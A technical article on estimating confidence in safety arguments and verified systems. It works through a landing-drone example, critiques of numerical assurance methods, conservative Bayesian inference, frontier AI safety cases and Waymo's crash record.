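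Evidence from real landings can share a flaw with the certificate too. The engineers might use the same poor weather records to set the gusts in the plant model and to choose typical days for test flights. If there is a 0.5% chance that such a mistake has invalidated both legs, the two legs together still leave about 0.5% doubt.

A good result can also lower confidence in the model behind a certificate. If experienced engineers expect a design to perform poorly in wind, but it gets a certificate of 10⁻⁶ at the first attempt, they should check whether the model's gusts are too weak before relying on the certificate.

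### The dispute over numbers

Developers usually present arguments like these in a safety case, which sets out the evidence that a system is safe and the reasoning that connects that evidence to the claim. Standards such as UK Defence Standard 00-56 often require one, and an assessor must decide whether it is convincing enough. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, reviews twelve techniques for expressing this judgement as a number. Five use Bayesian networks, six use theories that distinguish disbelief from lack of belief, and one uses weighted averages.

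Most proposers supported their technique with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Two teams went further, one by running an experiment with 31 master's students and the other by surveying 21 safety experts, eight of whom neither agreed nor disagreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate.

Graydon and Holloway changed the proposers' own examples slightly and got implausible answers from nine of the twelve techniques. For two of the other three they had no worked example to reproduce, and for the third the example was unsuitable. Their counterexamples include the following:

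- A technique by Ayoub, Chang and colleagues gave an argument about 21 hazards a score of 0.801. When the evidence about one hazard collapsed, the score fell only to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable. Relabelling 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, with no change to the system or the evidence, then cut the score to 0.079.
- With a Bayesian network technique by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, confidence in a system's safety was 89.5% when the assessor was 85% sure that the list of hazards was complete. It was still 86.4% when the assessor was 0.1% sure.
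- A questionnaire by Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues could give top marks to a hazard log kept by one hopelessly incompetent engineer and checked by another, because it asked whether information on their competence existed and not what the information was.

Graydon and Holloway do not object to probability theory, and they set Littlewood and Wright's network apart because it was built to study how confidence behaves, not to grade safety cases. They want anyone who proposes a technique to show that different assessors get similar results with it, that equivalent arguments get similar scores, and that systems with low scores have more accidents. Until then, they argue, people may trust a number more than they should.

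Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples arise because a single calculation is used for several purposes. In their method, Assurance 2.0, assessors first check that each claim follows logically from the claims and evidence beneath it. Critics then search for "defeaters", reasons why some part of the argument might be wrong, which the developers must address. Only an argument that passes both stages is given a numerical confidence. The argument with the collapsed hazard would not reach the calculation, because nobody could accept the claim about that hazard as true. The argument with the untrustworthy hazard list would not reach it either. When doubt about the list is milder, Assurance 2.0 multiplies confidence in the main argument by confidence in the list, so 90% and 85% give 76.5%.

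This handles extreme cases well, but assessors must still judge when a claim is credible enough to count as true, and they may disagree. Bloomfield and Rushby defend their method with reasoning and worked examples rather than the trials that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

Bloomfield and Rushby have also abandoned their two earlier calculations for general use. One multiplied the confidence in every part of an argument and the other added up all the doubts, so both gave very low confidence in any large argument, however well its parts supported one another. In the new method, the formula depends on how the parts are related. If two legs address the same concern independently, the assessor multiplies their doubts. If they may overlap completely, the assessor takes only the confidence of the stronger leg. Two legs with 90% confidence each therefore give 99% in the first case and 90% in the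 second. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying both formulas when the relationship is unclear.

The new method gives no credit to either line of evidence if the two are not independent, which is questionable. In the example, testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis, which examines a program without running it, gives 90%, so together they give 99.5% if independent. The assessor is 90% confident that they are independent, and multiplying by this figure lowers the result to about 89.5%, less than testing gives alone. Unlike the drop that Littlewood and Wright found, this one comes from the arithmetic. An assessor who fell back on the 95% from testing if independence failed would get about 99%.

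When the legs depend on each other in more complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building a Bayesian network for the specific case, and they adapt Littlewood and Wright's network as an example. They add a check on whether the specification is clear enough to test against. If testing begins only after a good result from that check, the chance that a faulty system passes its tests falls from 33% to 13%. They made up the probabilities, but the approach suits the drone, where a review of the plant model would protect both the certificate and any simulated tests.

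Researchers continue to propose new ways to calculate confidence in an argument. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) represents confidence in each part of an argument as a mixture of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It illustrates the method with a simple example, which is the kind of support Graydon and Holloway found insufficient.

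### Safety cases for frontier AI

The same questions now arise for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the older Assurance 2.0 calculations to part of a case about cyberattacks, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. To reach 95% confidence in this claim, the assessor needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. Barrett, Fox and colleagues thought this would be extremely hard to achieve, and the claim was only a small part of the whole case.

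Multiplying the example's illustrative figures for the components gave about 22% confidence, while adding up the doubts left zero confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example and kept the 22%. Multiplication is correct here because detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting down the system must all succeed in turn.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that several diverse arguments for the same claim might help. Two independent legs of about 91.5% each would give a component its 99.3%, but a 1% chance of a flaw common to both legs would make that figure unattainable. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) gives the same warning about AI agents, citing the work on multi-legged arguments to show that diverse evidence is not necessarily independent.

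Barrett and colleagues also had language models stand in for the experts who estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models with similar training may make similar mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. Many practitioners distrust such numbers whoever supplies them. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 people who work on safety cases had a negative view of quantitative methods. The one person with a positive view had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions about the probabilities.

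## How to estimate the probability that the model is wrong

So far the drone's assessor has assumed a 1% probability that the plant model is wrong, and nearly every claim for the drone has depended on that figure. Evidence for it can come from data collected where the drone will fly, from how earlier verified systems performed in use, and from expert judgement. None of these covers every way a model can be wrong.

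### Models with ranges of probabilities

A plant model is more likely to fit a new place if it allows for a range of conditions. Peper and colleagues build such a model from recorded data. They divide the vehicle's possible states into tiles, put the vehicle in each tile 100 or 200 times, and count how often the perception software gives each estimate. From the counts they calculate an interval for the probability of each estimate, wide enough to allow for the limited data. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which the vehicle moves from tile to tile with probabilities that may lie anywhere in their intervals. A program called a model checker then calculates the highest failure probability possible within those intervals. This is the bound β, which holds for any environment whose error rates lie within the intervals.

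To judge whether a new environment's error rates lie within the intervals, they record fresh runs there. For each tile, they start from a uniform prior over the error rates and update it with the new counts. They then draw many sets of error rates from the posterior. The fraction of sets that falls within the intervals is the tile's validity confidence, and γ is the remaining doubt.

In one benchmark, a simulated vehicle has to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of where the waypoint is. In four sets of runs from the original environment, the vehicle always succeeded and the validity confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with biased estimates, the success rate was between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the validity confidence was 0.0000 every time. The check separated the two groups perfectly, but the comparison was easy because Peper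 and colleagues left out environments with smaller biases, as they were not certain whether these fell outside the model. An assessor would need the most help with those environments.

In the other benchmark, a car guided by camera images must rock back and forth to climb a hill because its engine is weak. The proven success probability is 0.9991, but only for starts in which the car is already near the top and moving at almost full speed.

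The two probabilities combine as in the bound for an untested system, with β as y and γ as x:

P(failure) ≤ β(1 − γ) + γ

In the waypoint benchmark, β was about 0.42 and the lowest γ was 0.22, so the combined bound is 0.55. All 1,000 validation runs succeeded, which is enough to support a failure probability below about 0.5%, so for this vehicle testing alone gives a bound about a hundred times tighter than the proof does. The method would be worth using for a system whose certified bound is far below anything testing can establish, but γ would then have to be much smaller.

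The theorem requires the error rates of all tiles to lie within their intervals at once, but the γ that Peper and colleagues report is for the median tile, because the lowest value depends too much on tiles with little data. Their posterior treats the tiles separately, so if 20 tiles each had a validity confidence of 0.78, the probability that all 20 error rates were within their intervals would be below 1%. That figure is too pessimistic, since the safety bound may still hold when the error rate of a rarely visited tile is outside its interval. The median works well for detecting a changed environment, but an assessor should not use it as x.

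Tiles introduce another error, because a detector may spot an obstacle more often from the near end of a tile than from the far end, and a single count for the whole tile hides the difference. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) accounted for both this error and limited data. They used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve, to estimate how detection varies inside a tile, and widened the intervals to cover that variation. They proved that the resulting model is conservative with high probability, then tested it on an automatic braking system, using both an artificial detector and the real object detector YOLO11 in a driving simulator. Their model gave conservative estimates where simpler ones did not. This addresses the doubt about dividing a continuous world into a grid, but not whether a real street resembles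 the simulated one.

### How much recorded data can settle

More data can make the statistical part of the doubt tiny. Suppose the drone's certificate allows the camera to miss the landing pad in up to 5% of frames, and at a new site the camera misses it in 20 frames out of 1,000. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true miss rate at that site exceeds 5% is less than one in a million.

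The calculation assumes that the frames are independent and typical of future landings. A thousand frames from one descent share the same light and weather, so they provide little evidence about landing on a foggy morning. Counts also don't record the order of events. A camera that loses the pad for two seconds at a stretch can have the same miss rate as one that drops scattered frames, but it is much more dangerous.

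Rare conditions are a harder problem. If the operator records 1,000 landings without a gust outside the model's range, they can be 99% confident that such gusts affect fewer than 0.46% of landings. That limit is far too weak to support a bound of 10⁻⁶, because a gust that occurs on one landing in 1,000 and causes a collision one time in a hundred would by itself add 10⁻⁵ to the collision probability.

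Conformal prediction has the same difficulty. The method in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues ranks the errors from past runs and uses one of the largest as a bound on the next error. It needs no assumptions about the form of the model, but a finite bound that fails with probability δ requires at least 1/δ − 1 runs, which is 99 runs for a failure probability of 1% and 999,999 for one in a million. Checking a model against data at the level of the certified bound on failure probability can therefore take about as many runs as testing for collisions.

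The solution is to test the assumption directly, where an instrument can do so without a drone. A weather station that logs the strongest gust every five minutes collects about a million readings in ten years. Readings from the same storm are not independent, so they provide less evidence than a million landings would, but they still capture much rarer gusts than the drone's own flights do.

### When the model generates its own test cases

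*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) puts a prior on the physical dynamics, which Peper and colleagues take as known. The engineer supplies equations with unknown parameters and a prior over their values. An algorithm then draws sets of parameters that fit the recorded inputs and outputs, and simulates a possible future for each set, with random disturbances. The method certifies a control plan if few enough of these futures break a safety constraint. The resulting bound covers both chance and uncertainty about the parameters, so it takes the place of both β and γ.

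One test of the method used a simulated indoor farm growing tomatoes. After 75 days of data, the controller had to plan temperature, water, light and carbon dioxide for the last 25 days so that the harvest would reach its target with at least 95% probability. Each plan was run through 5,000 simulated futures. Across 200 farms, the method certified 155 plans, with a median bound of 4.0% on the probability of missing the target, and all 155 met the target. A planner that ignored the uncertainty missed it in 119 of 191 cases.

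However, Lefringhausen and colleagues drew the 200 "true" farms from the same prior and ran them on the same equations that the method used. The trial therefore shows that the method works when the equations are right, but not what happens when they are wrong. Every simulated future follows those equations, so if a real crop catches a disease that they leave out, none of the 5,000 futures will include it, and simulating more would not help. More data can even make the bound misleadingly tight, because the posterior narrows around the parameters that fit best even if no choice of parameters is right.

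The prior is also open to question. Published values covered only two varieties of tomato, so the prior also includes five varieties of legume.

An assessor who uses such a bound still has to allow for the probability that the equations are wrong. If that probability is 5%, the bound of 4.0% becomes 8.8% in the worst case. The assessor can test the equations by holding back some of the recorded days and checking whether the measurements from those days fall inside the predicted range as often as they should. This test finds only faults that have already affected the data.

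### Checking the assumptions during each flight

An assumption that held when the engineers collected their data may fail on a later flight. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposes monitors that run while the system operates. Each monitor gives a confidence that one assumption of the proof currently holds, and a formula combines these into a confidence that the proof applies. The drone might have one monitor for wind, another for the error in its position estimate and a third for its starting point.

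The formulas treat the assumptions as independent given certain other facts, and Ruchkin and colleagues suggest a way to model dependence in future work. How much the independence assumption matters depends on the logic of the proof. If the proof needs all three assumptions to hold, and the monitors give confidences of 99%, 98% and 97% in them, the combined confidence is 94.1% with independence and at least 94% without it. If the proof needs only one of two altimeters to work, dependence matters much more, as it does for two argument legs.

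A monitor estimates the doubt for the current landing rather than the average over all landings, so the drone can divert to another pad when the doubt is high. The assessor then needs to check that these estimates are accurate. Among landings where the monitor states 99.9% confidence, the assumption should fail about once in a thousand. Checking this takes several thousand such landings, with a separate record of whether the assumption held. Monitors also cover only the assumptions that someone has thought to list.

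### Verified systems in the real world

Experience with earlier proofs is the only evidence that also covers the unlisted assumptions. *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) describes a rare case in which researchers verified a neural controller and then ran it on a real car. The controller steered an F1/10, a small racing car, using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The plant model described the car's motion and used the geometry of the hallway to calculate the distance each beam should measure.

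A proof showed that a car starting within a 20 cm band in the middle of a hallway would take a right-angled turn and stay at least 0.3 m from the walls throughout the seven-second run. The model contained no random disturbances, so the certified bound on the probability of failure was zero.

In a real hallway with all the reflective surfaces covered, the car drove safely about 90% of the time. It crashed more often with the surfaces uncovered. Errors in the sensor model caused the crashes in both cases, as covering the surfaces did not remove all the bad readings. According to *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), metal and similar surfaces reflected the beams, so the scan showed gaps where there were walls. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by adding the same fault patterns, but they could not train a controller that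 coped with them.

For this car the plant model was certainly inadequate, so the experiment is more informative about w, the failure probability when the model is wrong, than about x. In the covered hallway w was about 0.1, so the worst-case assumption of certain failure would have overstated it by a factor of ten. Assuming that a bound is wrong by at most a factor of 100 would have been useless, because the bound here was zero and multiplying it by 100 doesn't change it.

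Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked at a different kind of software. They searched for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers. The proofs covered the protocols that coordinate the copies. In more than eight months, they found no bugs in these protocols, although mature unverified systems have many. They found 16 bugs elsewhere:

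| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a client's request arrived in more than one piece |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not rule out carrying out the same request twice |

All three systems had such bugs, but this does not justify setting x close to 1 for every verified system. The three were research prototypes, and a bug that needs an unusual trigger may cause very few failures. Fonseca and colleagues also warn against generalising from three systems.

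The location of the bugs is more useful to an assessor than their number. The faulty parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code, in systems of 20,000 lines or more. For the drone, the corresponding parts are the software that turns images into the state that the controller receives, and the software that turns commands into motor currents. Testing these parts thoroughly takes little work compared with testing the whole drone. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for such parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed the tests with these bugs in mind, so the tests may detect a smaller share of new ones.

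### From earlier systems to a prior

Companies often argue that a new system is safe because earlier systems they built in the same way have worked. In their 2018 paper, Zhao and colleagues turned this argument into a calculation. They assume that an unknown proportion θ of the systems produced by a development process are perfect. An earlier system with a long failure-free record is evidence that θ is high, but an imperfect system can also have a clean record. If R is the probability that a system from this process is imperfect and still completes n demands without failing, the probability that k earlier systems all have clean records is (θ + R)ᵏ.

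For the drone, an earlier system would be a controller that the same team modelled and certified in the same way, and "perfect" would mean that its plant model was adequate.

In a simplified example, every imperfect system fails on average once in 1,000 demands. The assessor starts with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the systems are perfect, and 90% confidence that at least 99% are. If ten earlier systems each handled 10,000 demands without failure, the assessor's doubt that at least 90% are perfect falls from 5% to 2.1%. With fifty such systems, it falls to 0.05%. If the original ten had each handled a million demands without failure, the doubt would still be 2.1%, because 10,000 demands are already enough to expose almost any imperfect system.

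These beliefs imply a value for x. In the worst case, the process makes no perfect systems if θ is below 90%, and otherwise makes the smallest proportion of perfect systems that the assessor's beliefs allow. The probability that the next system is imperfect is then at most 6.4% before any evidence, 3.5% after ten earlier systems and 1.5% after fifty. Most of the final 1.5% comes from the 1% of systems that the assessor expects to be imperfect even from a good process, so further clean records would hardly lower it.

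The example is optimistic because it assumes that imperfect systems fail often enough to be noticed. If they failed only once in a million demands, ten systems with 10,000 failure-free demands each would reduce the doubt about the 90% figure from 5% to 4.96%. A plant model that understates rare gusts could produce this sort of fault. Records of safe flights are therefore good evidence against gross errors in a team's models, but not against subtle ones.

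Zhao and colleagues also dropped the assumption of a known failure rate, and found that clean records can then raise the doubt. Their assessor stated one belief about θ and one about R. After ten clean records, the doubt that at least 90% of systems are perfect rose from 5% to 5.7%. The two beliefs allow a process in which slightly fewer than 90% of systems are perfect and all the rest are good enough to pass their tests. No other process consistent with the beliefs makes clean records more likely. To rule it out, the assessor has to state a second belief about θ and a firm upper limit on R. With a limit of 0.0095, fifty clean records reduce the doubt to 0.05%, but with a limit of about 0.1, ten clean records still raise it slightly.

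The calculation depends on the earlier systems being similar to the new one. Zhao and colleagues find this assumption most convincing for a product line, where the same team uses the same tools under similar budgets and deadlines. A looser group, such as all software written to a certain standard, provides more systems, but a critic could object that someone chose the successful ones. The researchers think few companies could offer close to fifty comparable systems. Large numbers are easier to reach when one product runs at many sites and each site counts as a separate system. A drone operator with fifty pads could count them this way, and the result would apply to a new pad that resembles the others.

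### Asking experts

All these methods need some numbers that only a person can supply, such as the starting beliefs about θ and the ceiling on R. As usual in CBI, Zhao and colleagues ask for only one or two points on a distribution, for example how sure the expert is that at least 90% of a team's systems are perfect. One point is too few for θ, because the worst-case prior then puts all the belief on a single value of θ and no record can change it. R is harder to judge, since it combines the chance that a system has a fault with the chance that the fault stays hidden.

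A regulator and a company seeking a licence could use the model to structure their negotiation. They first agree on the bounds, such as 90% and 99%, and then each states its confidence in them. In an illustrative case with fifty earlier systems, the company's initial doubts are about half the regulator's. Their final doubts are 0.05% and 0.12%, close enough that the disagreement doesn't matter. When they also disagree about the ceiling on R, 0.0091 versus 0.098, their final doubts are 0.05% and 11%, so they know to focus the negotiation on the ceiling.

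None of this shows that the experts' numbers are right. An assessor is well calibrated if, for example, about 1% of the models they give a 1% chance of being inadequate turn out to be so. Testing this takes many outcomes. If the true rate were 2%, there would still be a 13% chance of finding no inadequate model among 100. Testing probabilities of 0.1% would take thousands of models, and many inadequate models are never discovered. Physicists have also long been overconfident about their own measurements, which is another reason for caution about expert estimates.

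An assessor can at least make the judgement easier to criticise by splitting it up. The drone's 1% might consist of 0.3% for the wind data, 0.3% for the sensors, 0.2% for the software around the controller and 0.1% for the proof, which leaves only 0.1% for problems nobody has thought of. This breakdown makes the total look optimistic. The racing car failed because its sensor model lacked a single feature, and justifying a doubt as low as 0.3% about the drone's sensors would take strong evidence from real flights.

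### How small a doubt is defensible

Recorded data can reduce the doubt about one specified error rate to below one in a million. But the doubts about different parts of the model add up, so x, the probability that the model is wrong, depends largely on the least certain part. A track record of similar systems covers all the parts together. A record of ten to fifty such systems can support an x of roughly 1.5% to 3.5%, if faults in them would have shown up in use. Without such a record, an expert estimate below a few per cent is hard to defend, because nobody can check whether estimates that small are calibrated.

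The drone's 1% is therefore at the optimistic end, and 5% would be easier to defend. Using 5% raises the expected collision probability before the first flight from 0.01 to 0.05. After 1,000 safe landings, the claim is 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. The operator can still reach 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ by flying more, but it takes about 5,200 safe landings instead of 1,000. At one landing every five minutes, that is 18 days instead of three and a half. For 99.9% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁵, the number of safe landings rises from 257,000 to 440,000, or from about two and a half years to just over four.

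## What road testing of autonomous vehicles can support

Autonomous vehicles have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads without a human driver, so an assessor can apply the formulas from the drone example to a real record. Each mile counts as one demand, and a death counts as a failure. The assessor wants to bound the fatality rate per mile (pfm), the probability that a randomly chosen mile includes a death. The rate for human drivers in the United States in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or a pfm of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

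### Miles needed without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), used classical statistics to calculate how far a fleet must drive to show that it matches that figure. A fleet with exactly the human rate, p, has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If a fleet drives that far without one, we can therefore claim with 95% classical confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

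Zhao and colleagues asked the same question using CBI. Their assessor believes with probability θ, before any road testing, that the vehicle is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The engineering goal ε is then 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. Setting the worst-case confidence to 95% and solving for the number of fatality-free miles gives:

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

An assessor who holds the belief with 90% confidence needs 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure, while one with 10% confidence needs 476 million. The two methods require the same mileage when this confidence, θ, is just under 50%, so CBI reduces the driving needed only if the assessor is at least about 50% confident that the goal has been met. At 95% confidence, the assessor needs no miles because the prior belief already amounts to the claim.

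The required mileage depends much less on how ambitious the safety goal is than on how confident the assessor is that the vehicle meets it. A 90% belief that the vehicle is ten times safer than human drivers requires 76 million miles, and the same belief that it is only twice as safe requires 137 million. An assessor who finds "100 times safer" hard to defend can therefore choose a more modest goal and still need only half the RAND distance.

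### What could justify a 90% belief

The main driving software uses machine learning, and engineers cannot yet prove such software correct. Zhao and colleagues instead rely on a separate safety subsystem that brings the vehicle to a safe stop when the main software fails. This subsystem can be simple enough to work without machine learning and to be verified by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues would base belief in its reliability on the track record of similar verified subsystems, then lower that belief to allow for doubts about the data. Failure-free driving in simulation could raise it again.

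A safe stop is hard to specify. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. Other drivers caused most of them. When Waymo's vehicles made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious, for example by stopping in the wrong place. One vehicle that was not qualified for freeways entered one by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved round it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. A verified subsystem could make the same stop and still meet its specification.

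The belief that a vehicle is 100 times safer than a human driver also has to be limited to deaths that the vehicle causes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, but only 82% when it replaced the other driver. If 18% of the crashes that others start are unavoidable, a vehicle can be in 100 times fewer fatal crashes than a human driver only if others start fewer than about one in 18 of the fatal crashes that human drivers are in, which is implausible.

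### What one death costs

The RAND study also considered fleets that do kill people. Suppose the true rate is 20% below the human one, at 8.72 × 10⁻⁹. Over 4.97 billion miles, such a fleet would cause about 43 deaths, where human drivers would cause 54. The gap of 11 is just large enough, given the random variation in such counts, to show with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer. Zhao and colleagues compared methods for this case and for a single death:

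| Method | Miles needed after 43 deaths, for a claim of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ | Miles needed after one death, for a claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 4.97 billion | 243 million |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 6.33 billion | 948 million |
| CBI, 90% belief in the goal | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

With one death, CBI needs about 3.4 times as many miles as the classical method to support the same claim. The single-death column shows a ratio of 16 because its classical figure, 243 million miles, supports only the weaker claim that the fleet is safer than human drivers. Even that claim relies on an approximation that works badly for so few deaths. One death in 243 million miles is an observed rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile. A classical claim that the true rate is below that rate would take 727 million miles with no deaths and 1.15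 billion with one.

Much of the remaining gap comes from the floor of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile that Zhao and colleagues set for hardware failures. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so at that rate unavoidable hardware failures would kill one person nationwide every 300 years. Real hardware is less reliable than that. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* describes a Waymo that lost its front left wheel on a street in Austin in May 2025, slightly injuring the passenger. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹², or about three deaths a year nationwide, lowers the CBI figure from 3.88 billion miles to 2.2 billion.

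Zhao and colleagues then asked how much further a company must drive after a death to restore its earlier claim. Suppose it has driven 69 million miles without a death and can claim the human rate with 95% confidence. One of its vehicles then kills someone, and the company blames bad luck and changes nothing. With the floor at 10⁻¹⁵, the company needs another 1.49 billion miles, more than 20 times the distance it has driven. A classical statistician who had started with 275 million miles would require another 160 million.

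The mileage needed to restore a claim after a death at first rises with the length of the clean record, because a longer record supports a stronger claim, which is harder to restore. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, it peaks at about 66 billion miles, for a fleet that had driven some 20 billion without a death. For longer records it falls to about 9 billion, then levels off at 1/ε, or 9.2 billion. This last figure, which Zhao and colleagues call a ceiling, applies only to records of 100 billion miles or more.

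The extra mileage needed to offset one death levels off because the worst-case prior changes. In shorter records, this prior puts the favourable belief at the floor, where a death is almost impossible, so one death is very strong evidence against that belief. A vehicle that only just meets the goal, ε, would cause about 12 deaths in 106 billion miles. If the fleet has caused only one, the record is less probable for that vehicle than for one at the floor, so the worst-case prior moves the favourable belief up to ε. The claim p is by then also very close to ε. A death is hardly more likely at p than at ε, so it is weak evidence against the favourable belief, and offsetting it takes ln(p/ε)/(p − ε) miles. As p approaches ε, this approaches 1/ε, the average distance between deaths for a vehicle that just meets the goal. The required confidence and the strength of the prior belief don't affect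 this limit, because they add the same number of miles with or without the death.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it considers the mileage too small for a meaningful comparison.

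News reports describe two fatal crashes in that period. NBC Bay Area called a January 2025 collision in San Francisco the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. According to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light. Boing Boing (2025) reported the other fatal crash, in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. Waymo said that a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian while turning right, and that less than a second later another car struck the rider and drove off. A third death falls outside the data. In August 2026, Dallas police said that a car had struck a man and thrown him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

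Up to June 2026, Waymo's vehicles were involved in two known fatal crashes and, by these accounts, caused neither. At the 2013 human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, people driving the same distance would have had about three deaths. The table shows the lowest fatality rate one can claim with 95% confidence using each method, in deaths per 100 million miles.

| Method and prior belief | Counting deaths caused (0) | Counting deaths involved in (2) |
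|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1.10 | 2.3 |
| CBI, 90% belief in 100 times safer, floor of 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.29 | 14 |
| CBI, 10% belief in 100 times safer, floor of 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.91 | 16 |
| CBI, 90% belief in twice as safe, floor at a tenth of the human rate | 0.82 | 2.8 |

If only deaths the vehicles caused count, the classical method cannot quite support a claim that they match the human death rate. The fleet was 3.5 million miles short of the RAND figure at the end of June, and it was driving about 17 million miles a month. An assessor with a 90% prior belief that the vehicles meet the goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers can claim a death rate about a quarter of the human rate, or three-quarters of it if the 90% belief is only that they are twice as safe.

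If every involvement counts, no method supports a claim of the human rate. The figures of 14 and 16 are far above what the record suggests because their prior has a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, which is much too low for involvement. Even a perfect vehicle can be hit by a speeding car while waiting at a red light. With a more reasonable floor of a tenth of the human rate, CBI gives nearly the same result as the classical method.

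The human rate of 1.09 is closer to a rate of deaths caused by each vehicle than of deaths in crashes involving it. It divides all deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, so a death in a two-car crash counts once, although two vehicles were involved. According to Waymo, the average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. If that holds for fatal crashes, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would be involved in about five fatal crashes, and Waymo's involvement in two would give roughly 90% classical confidence that it does better. Fatal crashes may involve fewer vehicles than other crashes, which would lower that confidence.

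Counting only the deaths that the vehicles cause also has a weakness, because someone has to decide what caused each death. That person is the test's oracle, and one wrong decision could add billions of miles to the testing needed. If an inquiry found that a Waymo had contributed to the Tempe crash by stopping badly, the assessor who is 90% confident that the vehicles are 100 times safer would need another 5.2 billion miles to get back to 0.29. That would take about 25 years at 17 million miles a month. Waymo compares crashes regardless of fault, noting that fault is a legal question.

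The human figure is also a national average from 2013 that includes country roads and freeways. Waymo advises against using national averages because crash rates vary widely by location. The calculations assume one unchanging vehicle, but the 271.3 million miles cover many software versions and five areas.

### Why injury crashes support firmer claims

Injury crashes are much more common than deaths. Waymo's published figures imply that its vehicles were in about 183 crashes with a reported injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so the uncertainty is about 7% for 183 crashes and about 70% for two deaths.

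The distance needed to detect a given improvement is inversely proportional to the human rate. Showing a 20% reduction in deaths takes 4.97 billion miles. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 3.77 per million miles, about 350 times the rate for deaths. Showing a 20% reduction in injury crashes therefore takes only about 14 million miles, which the fleet drives in less than a month. On the record to June 2026, a classical statistician can be 95% confident that Waymo's injury-crash rate is at least about 80% below the benchmark.

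Prior beliefs matter much less here. Suppose a sceptical assessor gives only a 10% probability to Waymo's rate being at most half the human one, and is sure that it is at least 0.1 per million miles. The worst-case confidence that Waymo's rate is below the human one is still above 99.99%. The floor of 0.1 is easy to defend. In 24 of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI examined, another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, and such crashes alone happen about 0.2 times per million miles. But with a floor of 0.01, the worst-case confidence would drop almost to zero, because the assessor's 10% could then all be on a rate so low that 183 crashes practically rule it out.

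With so many crashes, the main uncertainty is whether the comparison with human drivers is fair. Waymo has to report nearly every crash, while about a third of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects its benchmark for this underreporting. Without the correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's vehicles were in 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers, and in 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction across all the crashes they kept was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin,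 where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The injury result closely agrees with Waymo's own, which makes it unlikely that Waymo's result is due to the company's choice of benchmark.

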